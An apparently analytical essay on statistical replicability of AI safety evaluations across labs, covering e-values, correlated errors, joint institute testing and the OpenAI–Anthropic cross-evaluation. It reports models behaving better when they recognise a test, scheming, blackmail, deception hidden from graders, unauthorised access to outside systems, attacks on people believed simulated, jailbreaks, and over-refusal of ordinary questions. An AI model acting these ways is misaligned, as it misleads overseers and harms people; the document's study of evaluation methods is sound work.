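A partial conjunction test can allow for groups that ran the experiment but did not publish. If *n* groups may have run it, the Bonferroni version multiplies the second-smallest p-value by *n* − 1. With two published p-values of 0.004, the claim that at least two groups have a real effect remains significant at the 0.05 level with up to 11 unpublished null results, or 13 groups in total. With two p-values of 0.03, the claim is no longer significant if even one other group found nothing and did not publish.

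Some failures to find emergent misalignment have been published. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson that found rates well under 1% in open models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a variant in which the model only reads harmful examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Its appendix reports rates of 0% to 2.7% for nearly all the open models and settings tested. These results make it less likely that many failures remain unpublished, but negative results are easier to publish once an effect is famous.

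Selection is probably a bigger problem for claims about which training data cause the effect. A researcher may have nothing to publish if a new dataset doesn't cause misalignment, so the growing list of harmful datasets can't show what share of narrow datasets is harmful. Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets have the same limitation, because they were chosen because they induce the effect. With human-written text, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents did not reliably cause it.

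Even if every result were published, counting papers would overstate the number of independent replications, because some of them share authors. Betley and his senior co-author Owain Evans helped write at least four of the follow-ups, and Mia Taylor, one of Turner's co-authors, has also published on the effect with Betley and Evans. An analyst should count such papers as one group's work unless different people collected separate data.

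## Joint tests by government institutes and the problem of dependent labs

Government AI institutes sometimes test the same models together, with up to ten evaluation labs taking part at a time. These joint exercises are less suited to replicability analysis than they might seem, because labs that share tasks, models and graders don't produce independent replications. Papers on emergent misalignment that share authors have the same problem.

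### From the 2024 pilot to tests of agents

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its original name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* dates the network's first two exercises to November 2024 and February 2025. The network published a third in July 2025, and two of its members have since run one of their own.

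| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | one model's academic knowledge, hallucinations and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea | whether two models follow safety rules in ten languages |
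| July 2025 | the same nine | whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |
| 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | whether agents leak data during routine work |

(Announcing the second and third reports, Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました* counts ten countries, so the published lists may leave one out.)

In the pilot, every institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. In its summary, the US government warned that small differences in method, or in how an institute hosted the model, could affect the results.

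The second exercise aimed to build a shared way to test models across many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the model grader's reliability also varied. Differences in results between languages could come from the model, the translation or the grader. If each institute tests only in its own language, analysts can't separate these causes from differences between the institutes.

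Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also led the third exercise (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). It had one strand on leaks and fraud and another on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants took their tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in how to test agents than in which model scored best.

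That exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed this up with more realistic office-style tasks. They also warn that automated and human graders may disagree because they interpret a task and its context differently. In a leakage test, for example, whether an agent was wrong to share a document can depend on who was supposed to see it.

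The network's stated aim is to align its members' approaches and refine best practices for testing. This makes results easier to compare but the labs less independent, so nine institutes that run one test are closer to one study with nine sites than to nine separate studies. Mouse researchers raised the same concern about standardised protocols.

### What labs can share

Labs can also depend on each other without planning a test together. The table lists some of the ways.

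| What the labs share | How it can mislead all of them |
|---|---|
| Tasks and prompts | Tasks that happen to suit one model favour it in every lab |
| Comparison scores | Every lab compares its result with the same published score, which was too low by chance |
| Grader | The grader misreads one model's answers in every lab |
| Testing software | A bug affects every score |
| Model endpoint (the online service through which labs run a model) | A fault, safeguard or hidden instruction changes the model's behaviour for everyone |
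| Access terms | The developer can delay or remove the same kind of finding in every lab's report |

UK AISI, for example, gives away its Inspect testing software and in June 2026 released more of the code behind its evaluations. Shared software saves other labs work and removes many unintended differences between them, but a mistake in it would affect every lab that uses it.

A shared supplier can have the same effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened in tests built by one evaluation partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The cases show that several Claude models can behave this way under those conditions, but they don't count as four independent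 tests of how Claude behaves elsewhere.

Labs may even analyse the same data. In 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity test 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcripts of those nine runs. Like rerunning a lab's code, this adds no new data, so it can't replicate the result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues collected new data for UK AISI by recreating the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found similar problems in other companies' models, though these were less prominent than in Mythos 5. This is better evidence that the behaviour is not specific to the original runs, but it comes from the same institute and a copy of the same test.

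### Evaluators inside the companies

Recent agreements with outside evaluators show that access terms can matter. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

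In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can check things outsiders cannot see, such as whether a company's description of its own tests is accurate. But evaluators who use a company's logs, tools and model versions will share any errors in them, which makes their findings less useful as replications. METR also works inside both companies, so if it found the same problem in a Claude model and a GPT model, the two findings would come from one evaluation lab.

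Redactions and delays affect the count of replications too. If a redaction removes a prompt or a description of the scaffold, other labs could be unable to repeat a published finding. If one of three evaluators finds no effect and its report comes out six months late, until then readers will see two out of two labs agreeing. A public register of planned tests, with their hypotheses, would let readers know that a third result was due.

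### What correlated errors do to a replication test

Suppose two labs compare models A and B, which are equally good. Each lab has a 5% chance of getting a one-sided p-value below 0.05 in A's favour. The chance that both labs get one is 0.25% if their errors are independent, 1.2% if their z-scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 2.5% if the correlation is 0.8.

For a single hypothesis, the larger-p-value test is still valid when the labs are dependent, because its 5% limit on false positives doesn't require independence. But the labs' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

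Methods that combine the strength of several results can fail more badly. In the language-processing simulation with correlated datasets, Fisher's method overclaimed in nearly a quarter of runs. The two-stage test also loses its guarantee, because that guarantee requires independent studies.

Correlated errors also affect the empirical Bayes method. In the worked example from the diabetes analysis, two z-scores of 3 gave a probability of 0.002 that neither study had an effect. If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the priors stay the same, the correct probability is about 0.047, or 20 times as high, because the same chance error can now produce both scores. The total probability of no replication rises less, from 0.045 to 0.056, because correlated errors also make it less likely that an effect in only one study would produce two matching scores.

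Adding labs helps less than it seems to. If *n* labs are equally precise and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as precise as that of this many independent labs:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five labs are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of labs is worth more than two.

Labs that share a baseline can easily get correlated results. Suppose several labs test a new model and compare their scores with the same published score for an older model. If all the scores are equally noisy, half the variance in each lab's gap comes from the published score, so any two labs' gaps have a correlation of 0.5. Labs can avoid this by running the older model themselves.

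Shared tasks also cause correlated errors if the claim is about what NIST calls generalised accuracy. The choice of tasks then adds random error to each lab's estimate, and labs that use the same 200 tasks share that error.

### e-values and the e-Filter method

*Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* introduces e-Filter, a method for labs whose errors are correlated to an unknown degree. It replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis, with larger values meaning stronger evidence. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that don't favour the bettor if the null is true. In that case, the chance of turning one dollar into 20 or more is at most one in 20.

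The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on correlation. The product of several p-values has no such property.

An analyst can convert a p-value into an e-value with a formula called a calibrator. The paper uses

e = *κ* × p^(*κ* − 1)

where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *κ* at 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50 and a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. The conversion loses some strength, since an e-value of 5 guarantees only that the chance of a result this extreme is at most one in five.

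To look for effects in at least two of five labs, e-Filter works as follows:

1. For each hypothesis, multiply the smallest and second-smallest p-values by four and convert each to an e-value. The second is based on the Bonferroni partial conjunction p-value.
2. Choose a trial cut-off, such as 10. Count the hypotheses for which the first e-value is above it (the survivors) and those for which the second is too (the claims).
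3. Estimate the share of false claims as the number of survivors divided by the cut-off and by the number of claims.
4. Use the lowest cut-off that keeps this estimate within the permitted FDR.

Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and the permitted FDR is 20%. At a cut-off of 10, there are 80 survivors and 40 claims, so the estimated FDR is 80 ÷ 10 ÷ 40 = 20%. With *κ* at 0.5, this cut-off accepts a hypothesis if its second-smallest p-value is below 0.000625. For a list of 40 claims, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the Bonferroni values would require a stricter threshold of 0.0002. e-Filter can be more lenient because it corrects for the 80 survivors instead of all 10,000 hypotheses.

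The paper compares five methods in a simulation with five studies and 10,000 hypotheses, where a claim requires an effect in at least two studies. The permitted FDR is 20%. AdaFilter, CoFilter and ParFilter all assume independent studies, and they exceed this limit when the correlation between studies is moderate or high. The Bonferroni method and e-Filter stay below it at every correlation, and e-Filter has nearly 20% more power than Bonferroni.

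The table shows results from a second set of simulations, averaged over six designs with two to eight studies, again with a 20% limit.

| Correlation between studies | AdaFilter: FDR | Bonferroni: FDR | Bonferroni: replicated effects found | e-Filter: FDR | e-Filter: replicated effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5% | 0.2% | 75.6% | 0.6% | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 25.7% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 1.5% | 89.8% |
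| 0.6 | 47.8% | 1.1% | 77.0% | 4.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 70.8% | 2.9% | 78.2% | 11.2% | 90.5% |

AdaFilter finds about 98% of the replicated effects at every correlation, but at a correlation of 0.8 most of its claims are false. An analyst who saw only the long list of findings could not tell that most were false.

e-Filter's advantage depends on real effects being rare. In another simulation, the studies shared a control group, much as AI labs might share a published score. When 98% of hypotheses had no effect in any study, one version of e-Filter found 36% of the replicated effects and Bonferroni found 20%. When the share was 80%, e-Filter found 18% and Bonferroni still found 20%. Real differences between AI models are common, so the simpler Bonferroni method may be the better choice for them.

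The theory also assumes that p-values within each study are independent. This isn't true of AI comparisons when one model appears in many pairs, although e-Filter's FDR stayed within the limit in simulations that broke this assumption. The proof that the FDR stays within the limit holds as the number of hypotheses grows without bound. For 10,000 hypotheses and a 20% limit, the guaranteed ceiling can be as high as 39%, though with a 5% limit the same formula gives 2.4%, which is within the limit. The theory also requires *κ* to be above a minimum that depends on the unknown correlation, but the simulations use the value that yields the most discoveries. This worked in the cases the paper tried, but it could fail if the studies were almost copies of each other.

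### A bias that every lab shares

e-Filter allows for correlated noise, meaning luck that affects several labs at once. It still needs each lab's p-value to be valid on its own. A shared bias breaks this requirement, because it pushes every lab's result in the same direction each time they run the test.

Models that suspect they are being tested may cause such a bias. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

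Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 30% of real conversations. A recognises when it is being tested and misbehaves in only 10% of test runs, while B misbehaves in 30% of them. Five labs each run both models 400 times. Each lab should find a gap of about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points and a z-score above 7. All five conclude that A is safer, and this finding would count as replicated under every method described so far.

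The methods would be right in a narrow sense, because the difference is present in all five labs' measurements, but it isn't present in ordinary use. A random-lab model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the gap is the same in all five labs. Adding a sixth lab with the same kind of test would make everyone more confident in the finding without revealing the problem.

The 96% figure doesn't show how large the bias is, since a model can consider whether it is in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic came closer to measuring the bias when it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't report whether those choices made the model look better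 or worse, or by how much.

An informal experiment gives an idea of how large this could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task with an incentive to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
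|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Gap between them | 23 points | 46 points |

The line doubled the gap. If every lab's prompt revealed the test as clearly as this one did, the labs could agree on 46 points and all be wrong about a setting without such a line. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. But they show why comparing two models doesn't always remove the bias, which cancels out only if both models respond to the test in the same way.

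The bias can also make models look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. Peralice's line may have had such an effect on Fable 5.2 because it mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour.

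A model may also do harm because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Since the bias can go either way, labs can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

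Agreement between labs doesn't establish why models behaved as they did. UK AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict the same test scores, so repeating the test in a third lab wouldn't show which is right.

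Testing models from other developers does not avoid the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the research lab Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and other Chinese models can recognise a test. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months.

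To detect a shared bias, at least one lab has to change the feature that the others share. That lab could run each task with and without clues that the task is a test, as peralice did, and check whether the difference between the models stays the same. One lab that does this provides more information about the bias than ten additional labs that keep the clues.

Labs can also build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how a new model will behave. Such a test should look less artificial to the model, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see this kind of data because users' conversations are private. A second lab could repeat the test only if its access agreement covered the conversations, and it should then draw its own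 sample and use its own grader.

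## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other company's models. The companies shared little except the models, so they were less likely to make the same error than the government institutes in the joint exercises, which shared tasks and methods. But the companies also tested few of the same claims.

### What each company tested

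OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models and also ran its own for comparison, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*. Each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards around its models because they would have interfered with the tests. The table lists OpenAI's main tests.

| OpenAI's test | What the model had to do | Main result |
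|---|---|---|
| Password protection | keep a password in its instructions secret from the user | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Conflicting instructions | follow its original instructions while a user pushes against them | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | refuse 60 forbidden requests, each disguised in about 20 ways | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly behind |
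| Maths tutoring | guide a student without giving away the answer | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
| Factual questions | answer from memory or decline | Claude models declined up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | do a simulated job in which lying or breaking a rule pays off | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini most |

OpenAI designed the scheming test with Apollo Research, using 13 simulated jobs. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and can then get a much better result by using it. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and averaged the 13 scheming rates. This average doesn't show how scheming was distributed across jobs. A model that schemed in every run of one job and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, the same as a model that schemed in 7.7% of the runs of every job.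 OpenAI therefore also counted, for each model, how many jobs had a rate of zero, how many had a rate below 5%, and how many had a rate below 50%.

Anthropic relied more on automated investigation. An AI agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Other agents generated thousands of simulated conversations, and researchers built scenarios by hand to see whether models would blackmail someone or leak documents. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model was sycophantic at times, and every model would attempt blackmail if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason. On most measures, o3 was better aligned than Opus 4.

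These results are now out of date. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the companies published their findings in August 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic was testing much newer models from six developers. But the design of the exercise still matters because the companies have discussed another one, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026.

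### Trying to fill in a two-lab table

The table below is an attempt to match the two companies' findings, with one row for each claim.

| Claim | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests | Did both test the same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 misbehaves less than Opus 4 | yes, on most measures | yes for scheming, no for conflicting instructions | partly |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 help with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models | yes | yes | nearly |
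| o4-mini helps with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models | yes | no, slightly less readily | nearly |
| o3 refuses more often than the Claude models | yes | no, far less often | no |
| Opus 4 is more sycophantic than o3 | yes | no comparable test | no |
| Opus 4 makes fewer factual errors than o3 | no comparable test | yes | no |

The agreement about o3 in the first row is the best candidate for a replicated finding. OpenAI described Anthropic's results as external validation of what it had already found about its reasoning models. But Anthropic tested for misbehaviour such as sycophancy and help with crimes, while OpenAI's scheming test looked at broken promises and false reports of finished work, so the agreement is a loose conceptual replication of the claim that o3 behaves better than Opus 4. Opus 4 also did better on another OpenAI test, so an analyst who matched Anthropic's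 result with the scheming test would be choosing the match after seeing the results.

The evidence from the scheming test may not be statistically significant, either. Each model had 1,300 runs but only 13 jobs, and the rates varied a lot between jobs. If each job counts once and there are no ties, the one-sided p-value is below 0.05 only if o3 had a lower rate than Opus 4 in at least ten jobs. With nine jobs, it would be 0.13.

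OpenAI's broader claim that reasoning models did best has less support than the claim about o3, because o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did badly in Anthropic's misuse tests and OpenAI's scheming test.

In the third row, the labs' results point in opposite directions, perhaps because their requests differed. Anthropic found that o4-mini often needed little more than a direct request to comply, while OpenAI disguised its requests, such as by translating them or asking how people did something "in the past". OpenAI also drew its 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit, which it had presumably trained its models to refuse. An analyst who recorded only "resists misuse" for both labs would miss these differences.

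The two findings in the fourth row are compatible, though they look like a disagreement, because they concern different kinds of refusal and a model can easily show one without the other. Anthropic found that o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, more than any other model. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure.

Even a single lab may test different hypotheses on different models. In an earlier Anthropic study of blackmail, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80% (Fortune, 2025). The rate for o3 was 9%, but according to iAfrica, o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the prompts, so Anthropic left them out of the main results and tested them in an adjusted scenario. The gap between 96% and 9% therefore reflects differences in both the models and the tests.

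VentureBeat reported that both companies used SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, which could have supplied a properly matched row. But OpenAI's report contains no results from it.

OpenAI said it was not attempting exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. The lack of overlap also suited the exercise's purpose. Anthropic argued that designing scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. Two labs that test different scenarios will find more problems than two that repeat each other's tests, but will replicate fewer findings.

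### Prompts found by attacking one company's models

For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI used conversations that red-teamers (people who try to make a model fail) had found while working with particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then replayed the user messages from those conversations to every model.

This can create a difference between two equally good models. Suppose there are 1,000 possible prompts, and each model fails half the time on 100 of them and never fails on the rest. The two models share 30 of these weak prompts. Each model then fails 5% of the time across all 1,000 prompts. If red-teamers find model A's 100 weak prompts and use them as the test, A will fail 50% of the time and B only 15%. A second lab that used those prompts would find the same gap, so the gap would pass a replicability test.

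OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said that the Claude models' lead over o3 on this test was to be expected. The same bias makes results in o3's favour more convincing. OpenAI developed almost all the scheming scenarios by attacking its own smaller reasoning models, mainly o3-mini, yet o3 had one of the lowest scheming rates. Anthropic's tests may also have put o3 at a disadvantage, though it still did better than Opus 4. Most of those tests used text-based scaffolds that went against OpenAI's advice for its models, and Claude models did much of the scoring.

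(There may also be a bias in the other direction. A company that runs a test regularly can use the results to improve its own models, and its rival's models don't get that benefit.)

Prompts can favour one model even if nobody selected them by attacking one of the models. In the tutoring test, Sonnet 4 was good at resisting appeals to outside authority, such as a message from a "program director", but often accepted claims that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 had the opposite pattern. Suppose each model gives away the answer on 5% of the prompts it is good at resisting and 30% of the others. If 70% of a lab's prompts appeal to authority and the rest claim that the rules have changed, Sonnet 4 fails 12.5% of the time and o3 fails 22.5%. If the proportions are reversed, so are the failure rates. Two labs could follow the same definition of the behaviour, write fair prompts and still reach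 significant results in opposite directions.

The instructions given to the model can matter just as much. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that the Claude models lacked. OpenAI left it out of the tutoring comparison to treat the models alike. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out is reasonable for the comparison, but a company choosing a tutoring model would want the scores with it included.

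### A difference that came from the grader

In the jailbreak test, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers that the automated grader marked as failures and concluded that grader errors caused most of the gap.

The grader tended to accept a blunt refusal but fail a more nuanced one. In one example, a landlord asked how to hide a dislike of babies, old people and people with disabilities from prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed legitimate criteria, such as rental history, and told the landlord to apply them equally, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with the two Claude models.

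The scoring method magnified these errors because it averaged only the 10% of attempts graded most harmful. With 60 questions and about 20 disguises for each, that is about 120 of the 1,200 answers. Suppose a model resists every attempt, but the grader wrongly marks 12 answers, or 1%, as completely harmful. Those 12 will normally be among the 120 that count, so the score falls from 1 to 0.90.

OpenAI's correction is its researchers' judgement, not a recalculated score. Rereading only the answers marked as failures can't reveal harmful answers that the grader passed. A fairer check would have people regrade a random sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

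OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak still held after the manual review. The gap for those models was large, and the researchers found many real failures among the answers.

### Why two clean results don't establish safety

Suppose a model never schemes in 100 runs of one of OpenAI's simulated jobs, and a second lab also finds no scheming. This doesn't show that the model's good behaviour has replicated, because the usual null hypothesis is that there is no misbehaviour, and neither lab has rejected it. A lab can always fail to reject it by running too few trials. UK AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to test what the model can do.

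To claim that a behaviour is rare, a lab has to reverse the null hypothesis. It chooses an unacceptable rate, such as 2%, and tests the null hypothesis that the true rate is at least that high. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the chance of no events in *n* independent trials would be 0.98 to the power *n*. The table gives p-values for the reversed null hypothesis.

| Trials | Times the model misbehaved | p-value for "the rate is at least 2%" |
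|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 149 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.060 |

A clean result in 100 trials is therefore weak evidence. OpenAI ran each job 100 times, so the true scheming rate could still be almost 3% in any job it counted as "exactly 0".

With two labs, replication again depends on the larger p-value. If one lab has 300 clean trials and the other has 100, the larger p-value is 0.13, so the claim that the rate is below 2% in both labs hasn't replicated. Pooling the 400 trials would give a p-value of 0.0003, but this assumes that both labs' tests have the same underlying rate.

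The usual standard of "at least two labs" is too lenient for a safety claim when more than two labs take part. If five labs test a model and two show that it rarely leaks data, it may still leak constantly under the other three labs' conditions. A safety claim should require a low rate in every lab, so the relevant p-value is the largest of the five. By contrast, one sound demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something.

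If every lab must show a low rate, each needs many trials, even when the model behaves well. In work with Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, OpenAI reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but rare, serious failures remained. If a model's true rate is 0.4% in two labs and each runs 100 trials, there is a 45% chance that neither will see a covert action, and readers might conclude that the behaviour never happens. If each lab runs 300 trials, there is only a 44% chance that both will show that the rate is below 2%, although the true rate is five times lower. With 1,000 trials each, both would almost certainly show it.

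A 2% limit would be far too high for a catastrophic action by a model with millions of users. A lab needs about 3,000 clean trials to show that a rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

The calculation also depends on how many different prompts the trials use. If a lab runs three prompts 100 times each, it has 300 trials but sampled only three situations. Suppose a model always misbehaves on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Three prompts chosen at random would miss the problem 94% of the time, however often the lab repeated them. The lab should use 300 different prompts to support a claim about a range of situations.

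Missed events also raise the p-value. If the grader detects only half of them, a true rate of 2% looks like 1%, and the p-value for 300 clean trials rises from 0.002 to 0.049. A grader could easily miss deception. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning was usually explicit when the model planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when it then deceived. A grader that looks for explicit plans would miss more of Opus 4's deception than o3's. Labs may also see different amounts of a model's reasoning. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research, they had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

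A clean result may also reflect a bias that both labs share. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real.

Both companies built scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates they measured are not the rates in ordinary use. A high rate may be a poor guide to how often users would encounter the behaviour. A low rate in such hard tests is more reassuring, provided the tests include the kinds of situation in which the model would fail.

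### A redesigned exercise

Under the deal OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, each company would get access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data (Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*). Depending on what counts as data, the data rule could prevent a lab from keeping transcripts for a second grader to check. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also working on safety with Google DeepMind, which could be a third lab.

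The following exercise is constructed, and none of its numbers come from real tests. Two labs want to know which kinds of misbehaviour are more common in model X than in model Y. They use the two-stage test, with lab A running the primary study and lab B the follow-up:

1. The labs agree on definitions of 200 behaviours and register them, along with the claim that X shows each behaviour more often than Y.
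2. Each lab writes its own prompts and builds its own grader without seeing the other's.
3. Lab A tests all 200 behaviours.
4. The 20 behaviours with the smallest p-values go to lab B.
5. Lab B tests those 20 with new runs of both models.
6. An analyst applies both limits and publishes every result, including the failures.

The labs accept a false discovery rate of 5% and split it equally. Suppose that 12 behaviours meet the limits for a list of 12, and that no longer list works. The limits are then:

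- lab A: 12 × 0.025 / 200 = 0.0015
- lab B: 12 × 0.025 / 20 = 0.015

Lab B's limit is ten times as high because lab B tests a tenth as many behaviours. If the conditions of the theorem behind the two-stage test hold, at most 5% of the replication claims will be false on average.

The simpler alternative is to apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure once, to the larger of each behaviour's two p-values. For a list of 12, both p-values would have to be at most 12 × 0.05 / 200, or 0.003. The table shows how the two methods treat four of the 20 behaviours.

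| Behaviour | Lab A's p-value | Lab B's p-value | Passes two-stage limits (0.0015 and 0.015)? | Passes single limit (0.003 in both)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports unfinished work as finished | 0.0002 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 0.0009 | 0.011 | yes | no |
| Reveals confidential instructions | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | no | yes |
| Uses a tool that it promised not to use | 0.00001 | 0.21 | no | no |

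The two-stage test is stricter in lab A and more lenient in lab B, so each method can accept results that the other rejects. The single limit of 0.003 applies only if 12 behaviours meet it. If only six do, the limit falls to 0.0015 in both labs.

The difference affects how much testing lab B has to do. Suppose X shows a behaviour in 20% of runs and Y in 10%. For an 80% chance of a p-value under its limit, lab A needs about 360 runs per model and lab B about 230. With the single limit, each would need about 320. The same limits also work for claims that a behaviour is rare. To show that a rate is below 2%, lab A would need 322 runs without the behaviour and lab B would need 208.

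The labs must share the definition of each behaviour, or their p-values will be for different hypotheses. The definition should cover what counts as an opportunity to misbehave and how to treat refusals. On one set of questions in OpenAI's factual test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but the Claude models declined to answer much more often. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 wrong, while another answers 30 and gets 15 wrong. The second model's error rate is much lower per question (15% against 50%) but the same per answer (50%). Labs that used different denominators would therefore disagree about whether the models differ.

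The labs could take definitions from existing work. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 scenarios that human raters judged realistic, in six categories including honesty and scheming. Companies' own specifications for model behavior are less suitable. Researchers tested such specifications with over 300,000 queries and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The labs should also agree on the broad mix of situations, since the tutoring test shows that the mix can determine which model does better.

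Each lab needs its own prompts and graders, so that an error in one set doesn't affect both results. When looking for prompts, the labs can attack both models equally hard or attack a third model outside the comparison, but they shouldn't attack only X. Software such as Bloom, an open-source Anthropic tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour, could help each lab write prompts from the shared definition. But if both labs used it with the same settings, their tests might have the same flaws.

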